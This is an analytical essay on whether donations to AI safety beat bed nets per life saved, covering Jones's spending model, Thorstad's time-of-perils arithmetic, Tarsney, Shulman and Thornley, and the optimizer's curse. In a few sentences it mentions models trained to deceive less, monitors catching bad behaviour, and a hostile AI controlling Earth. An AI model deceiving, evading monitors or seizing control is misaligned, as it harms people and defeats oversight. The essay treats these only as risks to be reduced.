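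Some models of training programmes, prizes and workshops estimate how many years of research they produce, adjusted for the researcher's ability and the topic's relevance, but not how much that research reduces risk. Organisers can check some of the inputs, such as how many people attend and what they work on afterwards. The results can help a funder choose between a workshop and a prize, but not between a workshop and bed nets, because nobody knows how much risk a year of research removes.

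### What a government should pay

The most prominent recent estimate comes from economics. Jones estimates how much the United States should spend to reduce existential risk from AI, assuming that the technology goes ahead, rather than how much each dollar reduces that risk. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head, which is about $85,000.

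Jones's baseline assumes that the risk is 1% over the next decade, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending one full year of American GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the optimal amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year. When Jones ran the model ten million times with varied inputs, the optimal amount averaged 8.1%. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was low or the spending ineffective.

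The baseline implies that a donor's money buys very little risk reduction. Spending a year of GDP, about $29 trillion, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point (25 basis points), or less than 0.001 basis points per $1 billion. Even counting everyone in the world, saving a life costs about $1.4 million, nearly 300 times as much as with bed nets.

Jones can recommend such spending because the standard is $10 million per American life and the alternative is ordinary consumption. A programme that saved American lives at $5 million each would pass that test, even though nets could save a thousand times as many people for the same money. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025; an OOM is a factor of ten) made the same point, putting the gap between the two prices at about 2,000 times. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, replying that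 Jones was writing in terms that would persuade policymakers, who normally count their own citizens over a limited period.

In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that people who care about the far future should want governments to follow ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because voters could accept it and it would reduce existential risk almost as much as a policy based on that concern. A donor might therefore use Jones's result by funding advocacy for government spending. If $10 million of advocacy caused a government to spend an extra $1 billion, the donor's cost would be about $14,000 per life even under Jones's pessimistic baseline. That estimate depends on how well advocacy works, which Jones does not study.

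The baseline recommendation in the March 2025 version also seems inconsistent with its own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The model probably mixes units, since it values a life in years of income but seems to count ten years of spending as one. With consistent units, the baseline would justify no spending at a 1% risk and some spending once the risk passed roughly 3%. The researchers' median of 5% is above that threshold, so the broad case for more public spending may still hold, though not for spending 15.8% of GDP.

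The table puts the estimates on one scale. The costs per life assume that a catastrophe would kill all 8.3 billion people alive today, and they exclude future generations. Spending $1 billion on bed nets at $5,000 per life saves as many lives, in expectation, as reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by 0.24 basis points.

| Estimate | Risk assumed | Basis points per $1 billion | Cost per present life | Source of the share removed |
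|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill, 2021 | 0.1% | 0.1 | $12,000 | Their own judgement |
| Lifland, 2022 | 10% | 3.3 | $360 | An older guess by 80,000 Hours |
| Proposed funding bar in Lifland | Not needed | 1 to 10 | $120 to $1,200 | A price, not an estimate |
| Denkenberger and colleagues, 2022 | About 5% | 0.2 to 100 | $12 to $6,000 | A guess about doubling the field |
| Jones, 2025 | 1% | 0.0009 | $1.4 million | An assumption, varied in simulations |

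The estimates span a factor of about 100,000. Jones's figure is far below the others partly because it averages over trillions of dollars, while the others concern the next few billion. But Jones's formula also gives the first billion dollars only about 1.4 times the average effect, which rules out a few cheap and valuable projects at the start. Much of the disagreement among donors is about whether such projects exist.

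### What supports the share removed?

Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide estimates for AI safety work. Calculators published since then let users change each number, but how much of the risk doubling the field would remove is still a guess, typically between 3% and 10%. People who work on AI safety often guess higher. Lifland discounts their answers, partly because believing the work matters helps people keep doing it, and partly because those who think it's hopeless work elsewhere.

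Researchers have plenty of evidence of another kind. They can train a model to deceive less often in a test, or build a monitor that catches more bad behaviour, and measure the improvement. These results are real, but they are about particular models, and they are closer to showing that an insecticide kills mosquitoes in a laboratory than to showing that fewer children die.

Getting from one to the other takes several more steps. Suppose that, counting the failed projects along the way, $500 million produces a method that halves one kind of failure in current models. There is a 30% chance that it still works on the much more capable systems that might cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that the companies building them use it. This kind of failure accounts for 10% of the risk, and there is a 20% chance that nobody else would have found the method in time. The share of the risk removed is:

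0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.15%

At a 5% risk, this is a reduction of 0.75 basis points for $500 million, or 1.5 per $1 billion, and saving a life costs about $800. Experiments on current models support only the first number, the halving. If the other four numbers were each three times too high, saving a life would cost about $65,000.

A particular worry is that safety methods for current models may not work on future ones. Insecticide resistance is a rough parallel for nets, but GiveWell can adjust for it by testing existing mosquitoes, whereas nobody can test a safety method on a system that hasn't been built. *'GiveWell for AI Safety'*, a post about how to choose organisations to fund, takes the view that methods for current models won't carry over to more capable ones without a specific reason and a deliberate effort. The post sorts organisations partly by whether they have a plan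 for more capable systems.

The first two links may also depend on each other, which makes it risky to multiply their averages. If making AI safe is hard, the risk is high, but money probably removes little of it. If it is easy, money may remove a larger share of a much smaller risk. Suppose each case is equally likely. In the easy case the risk is 1% and $1 billion removes 5% of it. In the hard case the risk is 19% and $1 billion removes 0.2% of it. The average risk is 10% and the average share removed is 2.6%, which multiply to 26 basis points. Multiplying within each case and then averaging gives 4.4 basis points. A donor who takes the risk from one expert and the share from another can make this mistake without noticing, because the expert who gives the highest risk may also think the work has the least chance of success.

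The opposite pattern is also possible. If the risk is high mainly because companies neglect known precautions, money for policy work or independent testing could remove a large share of it, and multiplying the averages would understate the effect. Which pattern holds depends on why AI is dangerous, and that is as uncertain as the size of the risk.

GiveWell can compare its predictions about net campaigns with surveys from those campaigns. An AI safety funder can check whether researchers finished their projects, a company adopted a method or a law passed. These checks can show that a grant failed, but not how much a successful grant lowered the risk, so that effect might be nearly as uncertain after decades of careful record-keeping as it is now.

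*'GiveWell for AI Safety'* tried to evaluate what extra donations to particular organisations would achieve, based on about 20 hours of work. It narrowed a list of more than 50 organisations, too many to assess, to 13 nonprofits working on the safety of systems far more capable than today's. Six of them were openly asking for donations. It could not rank the six and gave no cost-effectiveness figure for any of them. A donor who accepts one of the estimates for the field as a whole would still have to decide which organisation should get the $5,000.

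## How much do the estimates depend on the far future?

If only people alive today count, AI safety has to reduce extinction risk by about 0.24 basis points per $1 billion to match bed nets. If future generations also count and humanity would otherwise last another million years, 0.00002 basis points is enough, and even the most pessimistic published estimate is higher. But humanity could survive this century's AI risk and still be wiped out by a later war or engineered plague. The value of reducing AI risk today therefore depends on how large extinction risk will be in future centuries, which nobody can observe.

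### If the risk never changes

Toby Ord worked out the simplest version of this problem, and the philosopher David Thorstad built an argument on it in *High risk, low reward* (2023). Suppose that each century of human life has the same value, v, and that every century carries the same chance, r, of extinction. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two centuries with probability (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up the centuries, each weighted by the chance of surviving it, gives the expected value of the future:

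v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand.

Now suppose a donor cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and later risks stay the same. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after, which add up to v/r. The gain is:

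f × r × v/r = f × v

Cutting the risk by 1% of its starting level adds one hundredth of a century's value, whether the risk started at 20% or 2%. If the risk is higher, the same proportional cut removes more risk, but survivors can also expect a shorter future, and the two effects cancel exactly.

A high risk lowers the estimated value even more for a donor who measures risk reduction in basis points. Removing one basis point adds 0.0001 × v/r, so it is worth a hundred times as much when the risk is 0.2% a century as when it is 20%.

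Many people who want to spend heavily on existential risk also think the risk is high, and treat the second belief as support for the first. Thorstad argues that the second belief weakens the case for the first, and tries several ways of reconciling them. One is to assume that later centuries are worth more than this one. If value grows in proportion to time, cutting a 20% risk by 10% this century is worth half a century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries, and with the cube, about 60. Growth adds far more when the risk is low. At 0.2% a century, a 10% cut is worth about 50,000 centuries if value grows with the square of time. Thorstad also supposes that a donor could somehow cut the risk by 10% in every century. At a 20% risk, even that is worth only five ninths of a century.

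### If the danger passes

The result changes completely if the risk is high now and will fall to a very low level once humanity survives this period. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's. Suppose the risk is r this century and s in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth v/s instead of v/r, and the gain from the donor's cut becomes:

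f × r × v/s

With r = 20%, s = 0.01% and f = 1%, the cut is worth 0.01 × 0.2 × 10,000 = 20 centuries of value. Under constant risk it was worth 0.01 centuries, so the fall in later risk makes it 2,000 times as valuable.

If risk later falls to 0.01% a century, the expected future is about 10,000 centuries, or a million years. Anyone who assumes a million-year future is therefore implicitly assuming something like a time of perils, with high risk now and much lower risk later.

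The danger also has to pass quickly. If the risk stays at 20% for N centuries before it falls, humanity has to survive all of them to collect the long future, and Thorstad's formula for the gain becomes:

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The table applies this formula to the 1% cut. The results are in centuries' worth of value.

| Centuries of 20% risk | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
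|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.8 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Thorstad compares this to a person's life. Someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend, but a long life ahead if they survive, should spend a lot on getting through the weekend. Someone who faces the same daily chance for a whole year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

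### Why would the risk fall?

Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting a fall in risk and finds none of them sufficient. Sagan and Ord both hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad objects that neither explains how wisdom would cut the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. A united humanity, for example, would care about everyone's survival, not just one nation's. But China and India each already have more than 15% of the world's people, so unity would raise the stakes for their governments less than sevenfold.

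Leopold Aschenbrenner gives an economic reason to expect the risk to fall eventually towards zero. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and safety more, so a society that allocates its resources well spends more and more on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available but has two doubts. In Aschenbrenner's model consumption drives the risk, whereas the risks people fear most come from new technology. Real societies also tend to underspend on safety, because each country would rather let others pay for it.

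The last reason is that people will settle other planets, so no single disaster can kill everyone. This would help against asteroids, but Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes this century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all causes. A hostile AI that controlled the Earth could probably reach a colony on Mars.

A donor to AI safety may instead think that advanced AI could itself end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single body able to manage the other dangers. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions for one paper.

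AI may be dangerous only once, when people first build very capable systems. Suppose that this danger is 10% and that all other risks stay at 7% a century, roughly what remains of Ord's one in six. Surviving this century is then worth about 14 centuries, and cutting the AI risk by 1%, from 10% to 9.9%, adds 0.013 centuries, barely more than under constant risk. The value of AI safety work approaches the large estimates only if a safe transition to advanced AI also removes almost all other risks.

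One reply to Thorstad accepts that the hypothesis is doubtful. As *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* puts the point, the enormous value of the future disappears only for someone who thinks the odds of ever getting the risk close to zero are themselves close to zero. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% after this century and a 99% chance that it stays at 20%. The expected gain from the 1% cut is:

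0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.21 centuries

That is 21 times the gain under constant risk. Even one chance in 2,000 of a safe future would double the value of the cut in risk.

The arithmetic is right, and showing that three arguments are inconclusive does not make the probability lower than one in 2,000. But the donor in this example is acting on a scenario they think is 99% likely to be false. The same reasoning would let a one-in-a-million chance of a far safer future outweigh everything else, and people disagree about whether anyone should make decisions this way.

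Not all of Thorstad's critics expect humanity to become safe on its own. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) suspects that humanity is doomed in the long run without a major change.

Rethink Priorities researcher David Bernard gave several reasons for caution about the time of perils (Rethink Priorities, 2023). His colleague Arvo Muñoz Morán modelled the value of the future if risk stays constant, falls once, alternates between dangerous and safe periods, or declines as people spread through space. In his models, the value of each period could stay the same or grow as fast as the cube of time. According to *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck, 2024), a time of perils followed by cubic growth makes the future 110 million times as valuable as constant risk with no growth. Published estimates of how much $1 billion changes AI risk vary by a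 factor of about 100,000, so assumptions about later centuries can matter even more than assumptions about AI.

### Three corrections

In a second paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) recalculated some well-known estimates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that the Earth could support 10 million billion future lives over the next billion years, so lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives in expectation. This calculation assumes that humanity will last the whole billion years if it avoids the present danger. Thorstad points out that even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long requires keeping the risk of extinction to about two in a million per century or less for ten million centuries, and people alive now have little control over most of those centuries.

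Thorstad then criticises valuing work on one risk as if there were no others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%, assuming that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. In the most favourable of their three models, a year of life costs between $0.13 and $5, compared with Thorstad's benchmark of about $100 for global health charities. When Thorstad adds a total risk of 20% a century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the programme also affects only this century's risk, not the risk in every later century, the cost is $250 to $1,000. But if the total risk is 1% a century, the programme still costs no more than $50 per year of life, which beats the benchmark.

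The remaining correction is to the number of future people. Bostrom and others assume that the population stays near what the Earth can support, but birth rates are falling almost everywhere. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who study population, project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Groups with many children might reverse the decline, or technology might do so by making it easier to raise children. Thorstad doubts that either will, because fertility is falling even in the groups with the highest birth rates, and washing machines and shorter working hours did not stop the decline.

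"Mistake" is too strong a word for the first two. Someone who believes in a time of perils can accept both corrections and still get roughly the original estimates, since they lower the estimates only when later centuries are dangerous. The population correction is harder to avoid because it applies even if no later catastrophe happens.

The table puts these assumptions on the same scale as the AI estimates to show which of them matter to a donor. It assumes ten billion lives per century, except where births decline, and a cost of $5,000 per life saved by bed nets. It leaves out the descendants of the children nets save.

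| Assumption about the future | Lives saved per basis point | Basis points per $1 billion needed to match nets |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count | 830,000 | 0.24 |
| Births decline, with 30 billion people still to come | 3.8 million | 0.05 |
| Risk stays at 20% a century | 5 million | 0.04 |
| Risk falls to 0.01% a century after this one | 10 billion | 0.00002 |

At Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate of 0.1 basis points per $1 billion, AI safety is less cost-effective than nets only in the first row, while at the 0.0009 implied by Jones's baseline, it is more cost-effective only in the last. Counting future people without assuming a time of perils therefore improves the case for AI safety about five- or sixfold, which is less than the uncertainty in most of the estimates.

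### Effects that later events cancel

These models describe extinction risk, but a more general doubt is whether anything done now will still matter in a million years. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney models how long an effect must last to outweigh helping people now.

Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Health programmes in poor countries would produce 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would slightly raise the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years, by an amount p. After that, each year brings some chance, q, of an event that cancels the effect. A later catastrophe would cancel it, because humanity would then be gone either way. So would the arrival of another intelligent species, which would have filled the gap if humanity had died out. The chance that the effect is still alive after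 t years is e^(−qt), and the value of the work is:

p × (the sum over all future years of the value of civilisation in year t × e^(−qt))

If humanity stays on Earth and each year has a constant value V, this comes to roughly p × V/q. Tarsney sets V at six billion years of healthy life per year, about today's level.

Tarsney deliberately guesses low for p. If all of humanity worked only on survival for a thousand years, it could presumably raise its chances of surviving by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Multiplying by V gives 0.00012 years of healthy life for each year that the effect lasts. To reach 10,000 years of healthy life, the effect must last about 83 million years on average, so q has to be below 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ a year. Tarsney thinks this threshold is extremely demanding, since the yearly chance that another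 intelligent species evolves on Earth might exceed it.

If people settle other stars, the long-term option does much better. Tarsney supposes that settlement begins in a thousand years and spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people around each star. The number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time, and the threshold for q rises to 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% a century. Thorstad reran the model assuming that settlers spend a thousand years filling each planet before moving on. That slows the expansion to a two-hundredth of the speed of light and lowers the threshold to 0.0000145 a year.

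The thresholds depend heavily on p, and Tarsney's value for p is about 500,000 times smaller than the effect of $1 million implied by Greaves and MacAskill's estimate. Even if only a tenth of that larger effect lasted through the first thousand years, the Earth-bound threshold would be 0.06% a year, or about 6% a century, which many people would find believable. A donor who trusts the published AI estimates therefore doesn't have to assume space travel or extraordinary stability to favor the long-term option.

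Tarsney also considers a donor who is unsure about q and about space settlement. Suppose the donor thinks space settlement has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and, if it does, that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that q is one in a million or less. The work on existential risk is then worth at least 47 times as much as the health programmes, even with the harsh p. Almost all of that value comes from the case where space settlement happens and q is that low, which has a probability of one in a million, on top of the tiny chance that the $1 million made any difference. Tarsney concludes that the case for the far future depends either on factual claims that are plausible but far from obvious, or on a willingness to act on minuscule probabilities.

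### The case without the far future

A donor can avoid these questions by counting only the next few generations. Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities did this for the next 120 to 180 years, assuming that population and quality of life stay near today's levels. In this model, bed nets avert about 19 DALYs per $1,000. A project expected to reduce risk by 0.2 basis points per $1 billion averts 13, and one expected to reduce it by 1.6 averts 188. Duffy assumed these risk reductions rather than estimating them.

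Shulman and Thornley go further and count mainly the benefits to Americans. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, they combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a 17% risk over the next century, or about 1.85% over the next decade, of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. They list measures ranging from monitoring wastewater for new pathogens to research on AI safety. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population of at most nine billion, the benefit to the United States is:

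0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million people = about 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

The $7 million is the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation puts on preventing a death. If the whole benefit came after ten years and were discounted at 7% a year, it would be worth $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share alone exceeds $400 billion.

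The figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by arguing that, of all the ways the decade might go given what we know, the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate.

Passing this test does not make the package a better buy than nets. Lowering the risk by 0.1 points would save five million lives worldwide at $80,000 each, and lowering it by 0.5 points would bring the cost down to $16,000 each. The AI part might do better. Shulman and Thornley estimate that AI safety and governance would cost up to $10 billion, which would match nets if it alone lowered the risk by 0.04 points. That is two fifths of the minimum reduction they assume for the whole package and 8% of their preferred figure. They also thought plenty of cheap work was left, partly because the world was spending less than $100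 million a year on catastrophic AI risk. Manifund's rough total for 2026 is $1.85 billion, so funders may already have taken some of the cheapest opportunities.

Shulman and Thornley prefer this test to an argument from the far future, which would justify demanding almost any sacrifice from people alive now for a tiny reduction in risk. They also expect spending beyond what the test supports to achieve little, because many measures reduce the same risk. If there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that an escape becomes an existential catastrophe, the total risk is 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, and then halving the other removes only another quarter of a point.

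The two approaches differ most over refuges, which are shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Refuges would save few people alive today, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives little reason to build them, but they could matter enormously to later generations. Shulman and Thornley suggest persuading voters to pay for them out of moral concern. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

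## Are high but poorly evidenced estimates likely to be too high?

Several published estimates suggest that saving a life through AI safety is far cheaper than saving one with bed nets, but they have much less evidence behind them. Donors should be suspicious of such estimates for a statistical reason that holds even if the people who made them were careful and honest, though it is harder to say how suspicious.

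### Picking the option that looks best

Suppose a donor compares four programmes, each of which would save 10 lives. Each of the donor's estimates is independently as likely to be 5 lives too high as 5 too low. The donor funds whichever programme has the highest estimate, and 15 times out of 16 at least one of the four estimates is 15. The highest estimate therefore averages 14.4 lives, although the funded programme saves only 10.

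Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In one example, three options are all worth exactly zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, so the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. This overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, a result that still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the paper's simulated figures.

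The donor with four equal programmes is disappointed but hasn't chosen badly. As the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the naive estimate is too optimistic, but the choice may still be right.

A donor can choose the wrong project when some estimates are much less reliable than others. Suppose the donor knows that nets would save 10 lives. Four speculative projects would each save 6, but each estimate is independently and equally likely to be 6 too high or 6 too low, so each project seems to save either 12 lives or none. Fifteen times out of 16, at least one of them looks better than nets, and the donor who funds it saves four fewer people. Coverage Critic applied the optimizer's curse to charity in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), and a commenter worried that this might happen when people compare AI safety research with cash transfers,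 because they know so much less about the value of the research.

GiveWell's estimates are also subject to this bias, because it funds the places and programmes that look best in its models. Its estimate of $953 per life saved by vitamin A in Niger is therefore probably a little too low. But GiveWell's errors are probably much smaller than the factor of ten or a hundred that Lifland allowed for in the AI estimate.

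### Combining an estimate with a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to start from a *prior*, which is what one would have believed before seeing the estimate, and to revise it only as much as the estimate's reliability warrants. GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky made this case to donors in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally* (2011).

Karnofsky compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. A beer-rating site handled this problem with a formula that in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. Under that formula, the first restaurant scores 3.97 and the second 4.70.

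Charities have no review counts, so Karnofsky uses the size of the likely error instead. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. If the prior and the error both follow a bell curve, the adjusted value is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by one over its variance:

adjusted value = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, x is the estimate, and e is the standard deviation of its error. Let 1 be the value of a typical programme, and suppose the prior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Two estimates then come out as follows:

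Estimate of 10, error of 1: (1 + 10) ÷ (1 + 1) = 5.5

Estimate of 1,000, error of 1,000: (1 + 0.001) ÷ (1 + 0.000001) = 1.001

The second claim is a hundred times larger, but after the adjustment it is worth less than a fifth as much, because the estimate is so rough that the donor can learn almost nothing from it.

Karnofsky thinks that people who simply multiply a high estimate by 10% or 1% to be safe usually don't reduce it nearly enough. If the prior is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate's standard error is as large as the estimate, an estimate of X should be adjusted to X/(X² + 1). An estimate of 10 then falls to about 0.1, and an estimate of a million falls to about a millionth. Assuming a 99.99% chance that the estimate of a million is completely wrong would only reduce it to 100.

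### How much depends on the prior's shape

*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* argues in reply that the results in these examples depend almost entirely on the choice of a bell curve as the prior. A value ten standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve is about 10²² times less likely than the mean itself. A donor with that prior has decided, before looking at any evidence, that no programme could be a thousand times as good as a typical one.

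Health programmes vary widely in cost-effectiveness. Even for vitamin A alone, the cost of saving a life varies 18-fold between countries. It is therefore more natural to apply the bell curve to powers of ten than to cost-effectiveness itself, so that 0 means as good as a typical programme, 1 means ten times as good and 3 means a thousand times as good. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on this scale, about one programme in 740 is at least a thousand times as good as the typical one.

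Suppose an estimate says 3, with an error of 2, meaning it could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. The same formula gives:

(0/1 + 3/4) ÷ (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.6

The middle of the donor's adjusted range is 10 to the power 0.6, or about four times the value of a typical programme. That is a large cut from 1,000, but it leaves the estimate well above 1.001.

Karnofsky said that the argument also holds on a scale of powers of ten. The critic disagreed, because good surprises on such a scale are much bigger than bad ones, which puts the expected value above the middle of the range. The expected value here is about 33 times that of a typical programme, and more than two thirds of it comes from a 6% chance that the programme is over a hundred times as good as the typical one.

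Suppose nets are known to be worth 10 on this scale. The speculative programme has about a two-in-three chance of being worse than nets, but its expected value is more than three times as high. Nets are the better choice for a donor who wants the option that will probably do more good, but not for one who maximises expected value. Shrinking the estimate doesn't settle which donor is right.

### Where would a prior for AI safety come from?

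Karnofsky admits that the choice of comparison group is debatable. A deworming charity might belong with other deworming charities, all health charities, or everything people do to help others, and nobody has average figures for any of these groups. David Barry, commenting on the post, showed how much the choice matters. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved for work on a parasitic disease and assumed that only one charity in twenty does that well. If the middle 95% of charities differ by a factor of 10,000, the typical charity saves a life for about $4,500. If they differ by a factor of ten, the typical charity does so for about $260.

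The table applies the same test to AI safety, starting from Lifland's estimate of $360 per life, which implies about 14 times as many lives saved per dollar as nets. It assumes a standard error of a factor of 100 and treats the figure for nets as known.

| Typical programme of this kind, compared with nets | One standard deviation between programmes | Middle of the adjusted range | Expected value |
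|---|---|---|---|
| As good | Factor of 10 | 1.7 times nets | 14 times nets |
| A tenth as good | Factor of 10 | 0.3 times | 2.2 times |
| A hundredth as good | Factor of 10 | 0.04 times | 0.35 times |
| A tenth as good | Factor of 3 | 0.13 times | 0.25 times |

All four priors seem defensible, but they give opposite answers. GiveWell looked at many charities to find nets, so the first row is too favorable to AI safety. The last two rows probably underrate it if catastrophe prevention projects vary more in how much good they do than health projects, which is likely because some prevention projects do nothing and others might save everyone.

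Health charities may be the wrong comparison group. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* suggests the search for large asteroids instead. Impacts of the size that killed the dinosaurs happen about once in a hundred million years, so the chance of one in any century is about one in a million. With around ten billion people on Earth, that is an expected 10,000 deaths per century. Astronomers ruled out an imminent impact of this kind for about $100 million, or $10,000 per expected life saved. That is only twice the cost of saving a life with nets, even without counting future generations, so a sensible prior can't treat such results as impossible. But asteroid risk is unusually easy to calculate, and the example doesn't support a figure of $360 for AI.

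Past estimates of the value of AI risk work give the sceptics some support. Years before Lifland's calculation, Anna Salamon estimated in a talk that research on AI risk saved eight lives per dollar, or about 12 cents per life. Lifland's cost per life is nearly 3,000 times higher. The field's growth may explain part of the difference, but Karnofsky reports the same pattern in GiveWell's work, where studying an estimate more closely tends to uncover more unwarranted optimism.

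Shrinking estimates towards a sceptical prior can also go too far, because some already allow for doubt. Greaves and MacAskill's result is deliberately cautious, and GiveWell has already cut the measured gain from deworming, so shrinking either further would count the same doubt twice. It is hard to tell whether this applies to Lifland's figure, because it rests on an older guess and nobody recorded how much caution went into it.

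In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high* (2026), the blogger titotal applied the curse to estimates of existential risk by simulating a researcher who ranks 100 possible threats to humanity and whose estimates are typically off by a factor of 100. The top-ranked threat usually seemed to have about a 1% chance of causing extinction, when its true chance was about one in a million. In a version with both speculative and well-understood threats, the top speculative threat seemed 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one, but was really a quarter as dangerous. For comparison, Ord rated AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war.

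The simulation is a fair warning about ranking speculative dangers, but the figure of 50,000 comes largely from its prior. The model assumes that every threat has a probability of at least one in ten million, and that threats ten times as likely are ten times as rare. This leaves only about one chance in a thousand that any of the 100 threats has a true probability as high as 1%. titotal chose this pattern because the sizes of earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks follow it, but accepts that the probabilities of different kinds of catastrophe may not. The figure is also sensitive to other inputs. It falls to about 1,000 with ten threats instead of 100, and by roughly another factor of 100 if the typical error is a factor of 10.

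### One chain of reasoning or several

Karnofsky never recommended applying these formulas to real charities, because the inputs are too uncertain. Coverage Critic also thinks the Bayesian remedy is often unrealistic. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Ord agreed that donors should adjust high estimates, just as we expect someone who scores 150 on an IQ test to score lower the next time. But he thought the real complaint was about careless expected values, which donors could fix by calculating them properly. Amodei replied that expected value may be the right goal but still a bad working method, since some things that matter are too hard to express as probabilities.

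*Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) describes the method Karnofsky prefers, cluster thinking, and contrasts it with sequence thinking. Sequence thinking means building one model of the decision, making a best guess at each step and accepting the result. The estimates that multiply a risk, the share of it removed and a number of lives are examples. Cluster thinking means looking at the decision from several angles, working out which choice each one supports, and limiting the influence of any angle that is very uncertain.

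If humanity will be nearly safe after this century, even Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate, a risk reduction of 0.1 basis points per $1 billion, makes AI safety 5,000 times as cost-effective as nets. A sequence thinker may doubt each step and still favour AI safety, because most doubts are too small to cancel a factor of 5,000. A cluster thinker would treat this result as one argument for AI safety and give it about as much weight as if the factor were 10. The cluster thinker would also ask how similar long-range efforts have turned out, whether informed outsiders agree, and whether the work has visible results, and might choose nets.

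Karnofsky thinks sequence thinking is better for coming up with ideas, because its assumptions are explicit and it can reach surprising conclusions, and cluster thinking is better for choosing what to do. Good forecasters tend to combine several models, but they can check their record and adjust the weights, and donors to AI safety can't. Another commenter, Jonah S., objected that charities may really differ by factors of thousands, and that people judging without numbers are bad at noticing this. If AI safety were 5,000 times as cost-effective as nets, a donor using cluster thinking would miss most of the good they could do. Cluster thinking also leaves its weights unstated, and Karnofsky concedes that trusting one's gut can be an excuse for believing what one wants.

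Agreement between independent arguments is the best reason to accept a surprising conclusion. If four independent estimates were all 3 on the scale above, each with an error of 2, their combined error would be 1 and the adjusted value would rise from 0.6 to 1.5, or about 32 times a typical programme. The published AI estimates mostly aren't independent, because they rely on similar guesses about how much risk a larger field would remove.

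### Probabilities too small to know

Clatterbuck's *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* offers a form of scepticism that applies only to very small probabilities. Some people ignore any outcome below a certain probability, and the usual objection is that the cut-off is arbitrary. Clatterbuck distinguishes small probabilities that someone knows from small numbers that express ignorance. Anyone can calculate that the chance of 30 heads in a row is about one in a billion. The chance that a new technology will wipe out humanity in some unforeseen way might also be put at "one in a billion", but the evidence is too weak to distinguish that from zero or from one in a hundred million.

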